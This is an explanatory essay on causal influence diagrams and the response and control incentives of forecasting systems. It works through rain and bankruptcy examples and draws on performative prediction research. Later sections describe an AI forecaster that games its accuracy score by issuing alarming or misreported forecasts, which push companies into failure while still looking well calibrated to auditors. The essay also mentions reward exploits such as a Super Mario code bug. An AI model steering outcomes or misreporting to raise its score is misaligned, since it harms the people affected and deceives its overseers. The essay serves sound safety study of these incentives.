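# Response incentives and control incentives in forecasting systems

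## The two incentives and how to read them off a diagram

A forecasting system gives an answer about something uncertain, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the price of a share next week, and receives a score once the outcome is known. The forecaster may be a weather model, a language model or a person, and the score may be a number used to train it or a sum of money. People who use forecasts want the answer to follow the evidence, so the stated chance of rain should rise when the barometer falls. They usually do not want the forecaster to cause the event it forecasts.

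An incentive is something a forecaster has reason to do if it is good at raising its score. A *response incentive* on a variable is a reason to let the answer depend on that variable. An *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive, is a reason to use the answer to change a variable, because changing it affects the score. A forecaster can have either incentive without the other.

The usual tool for telling the two incentives apart is the *causal influence diagram*, a picture of a decision problem in which arrows stand for causes. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as a way to lay out business and engineering decisions, and Judea Pearl developed causal graphs as a general language for cause and effect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2019) combined the two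 to work out what a machine learning system would have an incentive to observe and to influence. The method doesn't require knowing how the system works internally. One draws the situation, assumes that the system is capable enough to do what serves its score, and reads the incentives from the arrows.

### A rain forecaster as a diagram

Suppose that every evening a forecaster must state the probability of rain for the next day. It can observe air pressure only through a barometer, whose reading depends on the pressure. Low pressure makes rain more likely. At the end of the next day, a scoring rule compares the forecast with the weather.

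```
pressure ----> reading ····> answer ----> score
    |                                       ^
    +--------------> rain ------------------+
```

Pressure, reading and rain are *chance nodes*, whose values nature determines. The answer is the *decision node*, the only value the forecaster chooses. The score is the *utility node*, which the forecaster tries to maximize. The reading is also called the *evidence node*, because the forecaster sees it before answering, and rain is called the *outcome node*, because the score depends on it.

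An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first from outside can change the second, but not the reverse. For example, pushing the barometer needle by hand does not bring rain. The dotted arrow into the answer is an *information link*, which shows what the forecaster can see when it chooses. There is no arrow from pressure to the answer because the forecaster does not see the pressure, and there is no arrow from the answer to rain because saying "rain" does not cause rain.

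A *model* adds probabilities to the graph. For each node except the answer, it gives the probability of every value, given the values of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The forecaster's *policy* is its rule for picking an answer, such as "say 0.8 when the needle points to low and 0.1 when it points to high" or "always say 0.45". A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected score.

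A single graph fits infinitely many models, which assign different probabilities and functions to its nodes. The graph *admits* an incentive if at least one of these models produces it. Whether a particular forecaster *has* the incentive depends on the probabilities and functions in its model.

### A score that rewards the true probability

The rain forecaster's scoring rule is squared error, the standard rule for yes-or-no events, known in meteorology as the Brier score. Rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. The loss is the squared difference between the answer and the outcome, so an answer of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. The value of the score node is the negative of this loss.

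If the true probability of rain is $p$ and the forecaster answers $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

On the right-hand side, $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero exactly when the answer $q$ equals the true probability $p$. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the answer cannot remove it if $p$ is fixed. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, and a rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

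A small change can make a scoring rule improper, such as replacing the squared error with the absolute difference between answer and outcome. The expected loss then becomes $p + q(1-2p)$, which is a straight line in $q$ and so is lowest at 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent would do best to answer 1, and one who believes it is 45 per cent would do best to answer 0.

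Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, rain follows with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high, and the barometer is perfect. Under squared error, a forecaster that sees the reading answers 0.8 or 0.1. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on low-pressure days and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on high-pressure days, an average of 0.125. Without the barometer, the best it can do is answer the overall frequency of rain, 0.45, every evening, for an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The barometer therefore reduces expected loss by 0.1225 per day, which is the forecaster's only reason to look at it.

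All of this assumes that $p$ does not change when $q$ does. If the forecast could affect the event, as a public forecast of bankruptcy may affect whether a company survives, the forecaster could also lower its loss by making the outcome more certain.

### Which observations matter

An observation can be available to a forecaster without being useful. Suppose we add a newspaper that reprints the barometer reading every evening, and the forecaster sees both. The newspaper correlates strongly with rain, but a forecaster that has already seen the barometer learns nothing more from the newspaper.

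To detect such cases on a graph one needs a rule for when information can travel between two nodes, given what the forecaster already knows. The rule is *d-separation*, from Pearl's work on causal graphs. Information can run along arrows or against them, and whether it gets past a given node depends on how the arrows meet there:

- In a chain, such as pressure → rain → score, it gets past the middle node unless the forecaster already knows that node's value.
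- In a fork, such as reading ← pressure → rain, the same holds. The reading is informative about rain because both have a common cause that the forecaster cannot see.
- In a collider, where two arrows point into the same node, it is the other way round. The path is closed until the forecaster knows the middle node or something downstream of it.

Colliders are the odd case, as a faulty barometer shows. Suppose the barometer shows the opposite of the truth on one day in five, at random, and a lamp lights up on those days. The lamp is independent of the weather, so seeing it alone leaves the chance of rain at 0.45. Without the lamp, the chance of rain is 0.66 after a reading of "low" and 0.24 after a reading of "high", and the expected loss is 0.2034. With the lamp, the forecaster can correct every false reading, and the expected loss falls back to 0.125. The reading is a collider between the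 pressure and the fault, so once the forecaster has seen the reading, learning about the fault also gives information about the pressure.

Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is closed, which makes them independent in every model that fits the graph. If a path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model. An observation is *requisite* if an open path connects it to a score that the answer can affect, taking as known the answer and everything else the forecaster observes. In the rain example with a newspaper, the only path from the newspaper through the rain to the score is newspaper ← reading ← pressure → rain → score. The forecaster knows the reading, so this path is closed and the newspaper is not requisite. The reading is requisite because it is connected to the rain through the pressure, which the forecaster does not observe.

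In 2019, Everitt and colleagues illustrated the same point with a fitness tracker. A system recommends a daily calorie intake based on the wearer's step count, a proxy for physical activity that the system cannot measure. The tracker also estimates walking distance, but it calculates this from the step count alone, so the estimate adds nothing to the recommendation.

To get the *minimal reduction* of the graph, we delete the information links from all observations that are not requisite. A forecaster can do just as well without these links, since there is always an optimal policy that ignores those observations. In the rain example, the deletion removes only the dotted arrow from newspaper to answer.

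### The response incentive

The formal definition of the response incentive needs a way to say what the answer would have been, had one variable been different and nothing else. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, obtained this by making each node a fixed function of its parents and of a private noise term. All chance then sits in the noise terms. A full list of their values, written $\varepsilon$, describes one particular day down to the last detail. Write $D(\varepsilon)$ for the answer that a policy gives on that day, and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ for the answer that the same policy would give on the same day if someone reached in and set a variable $X$ to the value $x$. Then:

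*There is a response incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there are some value $x$ and some day $\varepsilon$ such that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$.*

The policy stays fixed when $X$ changes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe such interventions as coming after the policy, so the policy cannot adapt to them. If a prankster pushes the needle to "high" on a low-pressure day, a forecaster that learned from accurate readings answers 0.1, which is badly wrong. A response incentive on the reading is a reason to follow the reading, whatever caused it.

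There is a response incentive on a variable only if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. Suppose the newspaper always reprints the barometer reading exactly. A policy that uses only the newspaper then scores as well as one that uses only the barometer. Only the policy that uses the newspaper would respond to a misprint, so there is no response incentive on the newspaper. There is one on the reading, because a change to it affects the answer under either policy, directly or through the newspaper.

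*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the graphical test in its simplest form. A graph with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision, meaning a path on which every arrow points forward.

Some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. If a variable has no such path, setting it to any value leaves the answer unchanged under that policy, and one such policy is enough for the variable to fail the definition. Conversely, if $X$ has such a path, the path must enter the decision through a requisite observation. One can then choose the model's parameters so that this observation gives the forecaster information about the score that it cannot get elsewhere, and so that changing $X$ changes the observation.

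In the rain diagram, the reading and the pressure pass the test, and the numbers above show that this forecaster has response incentives on both. Squared error leaves only one optimal policy, which is to answer 0.8 when the reading is low and 0.1 when it is high. On some days, changing the pressure would change the reading and therefore the answer. The newspaper fails the test because it has no outgoing arrow in the minimal reduction. Rain also fails, because no path leads from tomorrow's weather to an answer given the evening before, even though knowing the weather would bring the loss to zero.

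### The instrumental control incentive

Defining a control incentive requires a slightly more complex counterfactual, because the answer might affect a variable in a way that is of no use to the forecaster. The definition has to isolate the part of the answer's influence on the score that runs through that variable.

One way to picture this is to give the forecaster two copies of its answer. One copy acts on the world only through the variable $X$. The other acts in all the remaining ways. If changing the copy that works through $X$ alone makes a difference to the expected score, there is a control incentive on $X$. In symbols, $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the answer were $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score that would result if $X$ took that value while everything else went on as under the actual answer. Carey and colleagues put it like this:

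*There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $e$ that occur with positive probability and some alternative answer $d$ such that*

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid e] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid e].$$

The running example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. Going online affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. To check for a control incentive on attendance, we keep the lecture offline, let attendance drop as if it were online, and see whether the test results change. They do, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision cannot change who is ill, so there is no control incentive on illness.

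The graphical criterion is that *a graph with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$.* If there is no path from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$, and the two expectations are equal. If there is no path from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ does not affect the score, so the expectations are again equal.

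For the converse, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and all nodes off the path are 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. Letting $X$ behave as though the choice had been 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. The incentive exists in that model, so the graph admits it.

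In the rain diagram, the answer has an arrow only to the score. No directed path runs from the answer to rain, so on any evening the rain would be the same whatever the answer, and the two expectations are equal. There is therefore no control incentive on rain in any model with this graph, not just with the numbers above. The same argument applies to pressure and the reading, which come before the answer.

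Only the score itself passes the test for a control incentive, and this is trivial because it just means that the forecaster tries to score well. On a low-pressure evening, for example, answering 0.1 instead of 0.8 would raise its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.65. The rain forecaster therefore has the response incentive its users want, without the kind of control incentive they fear.

### Wanting to control the weather

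The older notion of a variable's *value of control* is similar but gives different results. It is what the forecaster would gain if it could set that variable, whether or not it has any means to do so.

If the rain forecaster could make it rain every day, it could answer 1 each evening and have a loss of zero, compared with 0.125 with a perfect barometer. Controlling the pressure would help less. If the pressure were always high, rain would have a probability of 0.1 and the loss would fall to 0.09. The barometer can also have value of control. If it is wrong on one day in five and there is no warning lamp, repairing it reduces the loss from 0.2034 to 0.125. The graphical test for value of control is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to the utility node. Rain, pressure and the reading have such a path. The newspaper does not, because its only path to the utility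 node goes through the information link that the reduction deletes.

Value of control is the wrong test for whether a forecaster will try to manipulate the event it predicts. Any forecaster scored against an event would do better if it controlled that event, even when the event is rain, so the test cannot distinguish harmless forecasters from dangerous ones. Carey and colleagues raised this objection to the 2019 framework, using a chess program as their example. The program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about, so value of control overstates the incentives that shape its behavior.

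Value of control is still useful for variables that the diagram puts out of the agent's reach, because the diagram may be missing an arrow from the answer. The 2019 paper compares such a variable to gravity, which we may wish were weaker, but adds that a diagram is often only an approximation. It gives the example of Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which a learning system could in principle exploit to raise its reward without finishing the game. Whoever drew the diagram of that game would probably have left out the arrow for this. If the answer does turn out to affect a variable that has value of control, there is likely to be a control incentive on that variable.

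### How the terms changed

The names of these concepts have changed often enough to confuse a reader moving between papers. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said there was an *observation incentive* on a variable if seeing it before the decision would raise the best attainable expected utility, and an *intervention incentive* if being able to set it would. Decision analysts already called these value of information and value of control.

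Carey and colleagues kept the questions but restricted them to what the system can do. Their *response incentive* requires that the variable can affect the decision, and their *control incentive* requires that the decision can affect the variable. Besides the chess program, they gave the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Knowing the altitude would help the pilot, so there is an observation incentive, but there is no response incentive because the altitude cannot affect what the pilot does.

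In 2021, *Agent Incentives*, a new version of the 2020 paper, renamed the control incentive the "instrumental control incentive" in response to a critique. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Gorman and a co-author, had argued that removing a control incentive need not stop a system from influencing the variable. One of the 2020 paper's writers agreed in the comments, explaining that the concept covers the system's instrumental goals but not control as a side effect, and that the new name would make this clear. *Agent Incentives* also went back to calling the two older notions value of information and value of control.

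The most recent revision is a chapter of Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), that extends the 2021 paper. The chapter keeps the meanings of response and instrumental control incentives and adds a third concept, the *impact incentive*, for a tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence serves the system's utility or is only a by-product. This concept covers the gap that Gorman pointed to.

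| Term | What it means for a variable X | Test on the graph | Nodes that pass in the rain diagram with newspaper (leaving aside the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation incentive (2019), or value of information | Seeing X first would raise the best expected score | X does not come after the decision, and an open path links it to a score that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations | reading, pressure, rain |
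| Intervention incentive (2019), or value of control | Being able to set X would raise the best expected score | Directed path from X to the utility node in the minimal reduction | reading, pressure, rain, score |
| Response incentive (2020) | Every optimal policy changes its answer under some change to X | Directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction | reading, pressure |
| Control incentive (2020), instrumental control incentive (2021) | The answer's effect on X makes a difference to the expected score, under every optimal policy | Directed path from the decision through X to the utility node | score |

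### When a response incentive is unwelcome

For a rain forecaster, the response incentive is the good one of the pair. But a system responds to every variable upstream of its requisite evidence, and its users may not want it to respond to some of them.

The standard example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that predicts applicants' grades for a hypothetical university. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, the school affects the quality of the education, which affects the later grade. Race affects which school a student attends, and gender affects neither school nor grade. The predictor's score is its accuracy.

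Gender is an observation but not a requisite one, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the prediction, and the predictor has no incentive to respond to it. The school is requisite, so its link remains. This leaves a directed path from race through school to the prediction, and the graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though the predictor does not observe race. An optimal predictor might well have given the same student a different forecast if the student's race, and with it the school, had been different.

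Response incentives are linked to a formal idea of discrimination. A decision is *counterfactually fair* with respect to race if the same person would have received the same decision had their race been different. Carey and colleagues proved that an optimal policy with this property exists exactly when there is no response incentive on race. If there is one, any counterfactually fair policy is less accurate than the optimal policy, and a developer who trains for accuracy alone should expect a policy that is not counterfactually fair.

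Their own example, a predictor of car accidents, is more troubling than the one about grades. A person's race affects where they live, and their address affects how many accidents the authorities record but not how many happen. The predictor takes the address as input, and its task is to match the records, so a flaw in the records gives it an incentive to respond to race. The better it matches the records, the more faithfully it reproduces that flaw.

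Whether every such response is unfair is disputed. Once the grade predictor has an applicant's school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions, because the school blocks the path from race to grade. Race therefore has no value of information, and one can argue that the predictor has an incentive to use only the school. The 2019 paper used this distinction to discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments.

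Two universities might both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other uses department choice as a covert sign of gender, to shift the balance between men and women. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both cases, but only the second university may gain from knowing the applicant's gender. Carey and colleagues suggest that a decision problem should count as giving an incentive for unfairness only if a protected attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. This combined test would find no such incentive in the accident predictor, which seems too lenient for a system whose target is skewed. The test also requires knowing the decision-maker's objective, which is possible for a machine learning system, whose developers choose it, but often impossible for a university.

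Forecasters in general have a milder form of this problem. Users want the answer to respond to pressure through the reading, but not to pranksters, miscalibrated instruments or changes in how an agency compiles its statistics. Yet these unwanted influences are also upstream of the evidence and pass the test. The graph shows which variables can move the answer, but the people reading it have to decide which of those influences are welcome.

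### Limits of the method

The most important limit of the graphical test is that passing it shows only that an incentive is possible. If rain were equally likely under low and high pressure, the rain diagram would look the same and the barometer reading would still pass the test, but no forecaster would have any use for a barometer. A negative result is much stronger, because it rules out the incentive for every assignment of numbers to the diagram.

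A diagram can prove that a forecasting system has no control incentive, whatever the model's numerical values, which is what people worried about manipulation want to know. Useful forecasts require a response incentive, and confirming that one is present takes some knowledge of those values as well as the diagram.

The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their post that the analysis only gives a yes-or-no answer, and they leave a finer measure to future work. A forecaster whose answer shifts the probability of an event by one part in a million gets the same "yes" as one whose answer can decide the event.

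The tests also cover only a single decision. A forecaster that answers every day makes many, and the same post describes two ways of fitting them into the framework, neither fully satisfactory. The first holds all decisions but one fixed, but real policies adapt when something changes. The second treats the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but then we can't tell which answer an incentive belongs to, and this approach doesn't work when there is more than one agent.

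Their example of what can go wrong is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict the reward that actions will bring, and the actor chooses actions to get high estimates from the critic. By the single-decision test, the actor has no control incentive on the state of the world, because its objective is only the critic's estimate. It still behaves as though it had one, because the critic's estimates take the state into account.

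The analysis above assumes an optimal policy, so it describes what a forecaster would do if it were good enough at raising its score. A forecaster that training has left far from optimal may miss an opportunity that the diagram admits. Everitt and colleagues add that limited computing power and the choice of learning algorithm also shape behaviour. Training may also push a system towards something other than its score. Such a system could behave badly even if its diagram shows no troubling incentive, and the diagram can't be used to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

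Finally, identifying incentives requires knowing the causal graph. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller, Milli and Hardt that incentives cannot be inferred from data without causal assumptions. The conclusion about the rain forecaster depends entirely on there being no arrow from the answer to the rain. Leaving that arrow out is safe because the weather does not react to forecasts. Investors, voters and customers do react to them, so the arrow often belongs in a diagram of a forecast about people, and whoever draws the diagram has to check.

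## A public bankruptcy forecast that can cause the bankruptcy

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when people react to the forecasts of a *question-answering system*, a machine whose only goal is to answer queries correctly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed such systems in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an alternative to an AI agent that acts in the world to reach a long-term goal. A question-answering system looks safer because it affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals.

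Suppose a trader asks such a system for the price of a share one week from now. Anyone who knows the answer will trade on it, which moves the price, so an answer that would have been right if nobody had heard it may be wrong. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a forecast that a share will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, investors may lose confidence and the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward for accuracy.

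### One more arrow

The diagram for a bankruptcy forecast is the rain diagram with the company's finances replacing the air pressure and its published accounts replacing the barometer reading. The outcome node represents whether the company fails after people have read the forecast.

```
finances ----> accounts ····> answer ----> score
   |                            |            ^
   |                            v            |
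   +---------------------> world state ------+
```

The only new arrow runs from the answer to the world state. This creates a directed path from the answer through the world state to the score, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the world state. The diagram still admits a response incentive on the accounts, which remain a requisite observation because the company's finances affect both the accounts and whether the company survives.

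The 2019 test, value of control, does not distinguish this diagram from the rain diagram, so Everitt and colleagues had to point out separately that the question-answering system can influence the world state. The test for a control incentive distinguishes the two diagrams without this addition.

A diagram of a machine learning system needs the arrow from the system's answers to the correct answers only when the system's answers can affect the ones it is trained on. This happens, for example, when a stock predictor keeps learning from prices that formed after traders acted on its predictions. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct answers used for training come from a source that the system's answers cannot affect. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that such a system goes on acting as if its answers had no effect, even if they do once people use it.

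### The alarming answer has the better score

Suppose a company will fail within a year with probability 0.1 if the announced forecast is below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, lenders withdraw and the probability of failure is 0.95. The forecaster knows this and is again scored by squared error.

For an answer $q$ below 0.5, the expected loss is $(q-0.1)^2 + 0.09$, which is lowest at $q = 0.1$. For an answer of 0.5 or more, it is $(q-0.95)^2 + 0.0475$, which is lowest at $q = 0.95$. Both 0.1 and 0.95 are *self-consistent* forecasts, meaning they are still correct after people have read them and reacted. The forecaster minimizes its expected loss by announcing 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.0475 compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1. Announcing 0.95 instead of 0.1 raises the company's probability of bankruptcy from 10% to 95%.

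A correct forecast of an event with probability $p$ still has an expected loss of $p(1-p)$ because the event itself is uncertain, and this loss is smaller at a probability of 0.95 than at 0.1. More generally, if a company fails with probability $p$ when lenders are calm and $r$ when they are alarmed, the alarming forecast scores better whenever $r$ is further from one half than $p$ is. The alarm must raise the probability of failure above 0.9 for the company in the example, but only above 0.6 for a company whose chance of failure is already 0.4. The forecaster can therefore improve its score most by causing alarm when the company's future is most uncertain.

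To apply the formal definition of a control incentive, we keep the answer at 0.95 but let the company react as if the answer had been 0.1. The company then fails with probability 0.1, and the expected loss is

$$(0.95-0.1)^2 + 0.09 = 0.8125,$$

compared with 0.0475 when the company reacts to the actual answer. The two expectations differ, and 0.95 is the only optimal answer, so there is a control incentive on the company's failure.

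Under the definition, a control incentive can favor either raising or lowering the probability of failure. If an alarming forecast raised that probability only to 0.8, its expected loss would be 0.16 and the best answer would be 0.1. There would still be a control incentive, because the expected loss would be 0.65 if the answer stayed at 0.1 but the company reacted as if it had been 0.8. The forecaster would then have reason to keep lenders calm, which most users would welcome, but only because of these particular numbers.

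The calculation has a close counterpart in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits the loss of a new model into its loss under current conditions and the change in loss when conditions react to the model. It calls reducing the first part *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. If the current forecast is 0.1, switching to 0.95 raises the loss under current conditions from 0.09 to 0.8125. The lenders' reaction then lowers the loss by 0.765, to 0.0475, so the whole advantage of the alarming forecast comes from steering.

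The forecaster's track record would not reveal this. If the forecaster announced a 0.95 probability of bankruptcy for many such companies, about 95 per cent of them would fail, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would judge the forecaster very accurate. To see the problem, the auditor would need to know how many of the companies would have failed without the forecast.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

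The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which a false belief about a situation leads to behaviour that makes the belief come true. The forecast of 0.95 fits this definition because the chance of failure was 0.1 before anyone heard it.

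In a more everyday example, a bank whose model predicts a high risk of default for some customers may charge them higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. The model then underestimates the risk, because its prediction has added to it (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

A *self-defeating* forecast prevents what it predicts. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a poll makes an election candidate look certain to win, some supporters may stay at home, making the result closer. Some school districts in the United States predict each high-school student's chance of graduating so that they can help those likely to drop out and make the pessimistic forecasts wrong.

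A bankruptcy forecast could also be self-defeating. Suppose a regulator rescues any company whose announced probability of failure is 0.5 or higher, and companies fail with probability 0.1 if rescued and 0.9 otherwise. No announced probability is then correct, because any figure below 0.5 leads to a failure probability of 0.9 and any other figure leads to 0.1.

The forecaster's best answer is exactly 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the company fails. There is therefore no control incentive on the failure, because letting the company react to a different answer would leave the loss at 0.25. The diagram is unchanged and still admits a control incentive, but this particular model does not have one.

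### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Economists debated this problem long before anyone worried about question-answering machines. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He believed that any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He thought this made forecasting social events fundamentally different from forecasting natural ones.

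In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which nobody but the forecaster hears, from public ones, which can change the outcome. They asked when a public prediction could still come true, using the price of a commodity as their example. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

Let $R(q)$ be the probability of bankruptcy after someone publicly announces a forecast of $q$. A self-consistent forecast is a $q$ for which $R(q) = q$. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $R(q) - q$ is at least zero at $q = 0$ and at most zero at $q = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some $q$ from 0 to 1, and that $q$ is a correct public forecast. For predictions with several variables, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which generalises this result.

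If $R$ is not continuous, there may be no self-consistent forecast. In the rescue example, $R$ jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 at $q = 0.5$ and never equals $q$. $R$ also jumps in the first bankruptcy example, so the theorem doesn't apply there, although that example happens to have two self-consistent forecasts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) attributes to Henshel the objection that continuous reactions misrepresent social behaviour and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. The objection has some force for bankruptcies, where a lender may have a fixed rule for when to call in a loan. It is weaker when many lenders have different thresholds, because their combined reaction will be smoother.

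Even when a correct forecast exists, no one may be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole function $R$, including how far people believe public forecasts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

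Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more optimistic about whether accurate forecasts exist. He proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. His proof uses *outcome indistinguishability*, which requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

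This is a weaker requirement than being right about each company. In the rescue example, a forecaster could alternate between figures just below and just above 0.5. About half the companies would fail, matching the forecasts, although each company's true probability of failure was 0.9 or 0.1.

Perdomo also shows that such accurate predictions are often undesirable. For the bankruptcy forecast, this matters more than whether a public forecast can be correct, which is what Morgenstern's critics asked. In the first example, two forecasts are correct, but one of them causes the company to go bankrupt.

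### Several correct answers, and better-scoring wrong ones

Palacio-Vera's model helps explain when this happens. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster's success then depends more on its credibility than on its knowledge of the bank.

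Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example with three self-consistent answers. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure correct. The answer 0.8 is unstable, since a slightly different announcement would lead to a probability even further from 0.8, while 0.1 and 0.9 are stable. Heitzig argues that the question doesn't determine which of the three to report, so the system could learn to use whatever rule it has for choosing among them for its own ends. A later section on predictors trained without feedback from their answers covers rules for making this choice.

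Scoring by squared error doesn't settle the choice either. The expected loss is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the forecaster is indifferent between a forecast that leads to probable failure and one that leads to probable success. The forecaster can get a lower expected loss by announcing 0 or 1. In the reaction curve Heitzig uses, announcing 0 leads to a success probability of 0.05 and announcing 1 leads to 0.95. Either forecast has an expected loss of 0.05, although neither matches the probability it leads to.

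This can happen even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by letting the probability of the event drift from its original value $p$ towards the announced value $q$. If it moves halfway, the new probability is $(p+q)/2$, and the only self-consistent forecast is $p$. The expected squared error is

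$$\left(\frac{q-p}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{p+q}{2}\left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right) = \frac{p}{2} + q\left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right).$$

This is linear in $q$, so the best answer is 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half. It is half the expected loss under the absolute difference, the improper rule from the previous section. A proper scoring rule has therefore become improper only because the event reacts to the forecast.

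The forecaster would give a forecast of 0 to a company with a 0.3 chance of failing, which lowers that chance to 0.15 and the forecaster's loss from 0.21 to 0.15. It would give a forecast of 1 to a company with a 0.6 chance of failing, which raises that chance to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.2. The forecaster helps the stronger company, harms the weaker one, and misreports the risk of both.

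The problem extends beyond squared error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best. This holds even if the world dampens the effect of the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not self-consistent.

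Under squared error, moving slightly away from a self-consistent forecast loses very little accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The change in the event's uncertainty is proportional to the size of the move, so a small enough move that reduces the uncertainty lowers the expected penalty. In the first bankruptcy example, the company's reaction does not change near 0.1 or 0.95, so small moves don't lower the penalty and the best forecast is self-consistent.

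How much the forecaster misreports depends on the reaction. If a company's probability of failure is $0.6 - 0.5q$ after a forecast of $q$, because a worse forecast brings more help, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4. The best-scoring forecast is 0.425, which reduces the loss only from 0.24 to about 0.2388. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that forecasts are generally biased in a similar way when a decision-maker uses them to set policy, because the forecaster anticipates the decision-maker's reaction and uses it to make the prediction more accurate.

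These results assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. As Palacio-Vera points out, this is hard to know, which also limits manipulation. But the forecaster can exploit $R$ without knowing all of it. In the first example, it only needs to learn that failures follow high figures.

### Why a question-answering system needs only one of the incentives

Users need the response incentive, because without it some optimal policy ignores the accounts and its answers carry no information about the company.

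Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle, a common name in AI safety for a question-answering system, because they want its answers to inform and influence them. Its influence on the world is therefore not a fault to remove. An honest forecast might lead a founder to close a startup, or lead lenders to withdraw from a company that really is about to fail.

A control incentive gives the forecaster a reason to choose its answer for the reaction it will cause. The reaction that gives the best score may not be good for anyone. This undermines the main safety argument for question-answering systems, that their influence on the world is limited. Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2019 that this influence may be less limited than people had naively expected.

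A control incentive can also remove the response incentive. Suppose half of all companies are sound and half are weak, and a company's accounts show which kind it is. If the forecast is below 0.5, a sound company fails with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.4. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, both kinds fail with probability 0.95. A forecast of 0.95 scores best for both kinds, with an expected loss of 0.0475, so the forecaster has no reason to read the accounts. It announces 0.95 every time, and the share of companies that fail rises from 25 to 95 per cent.

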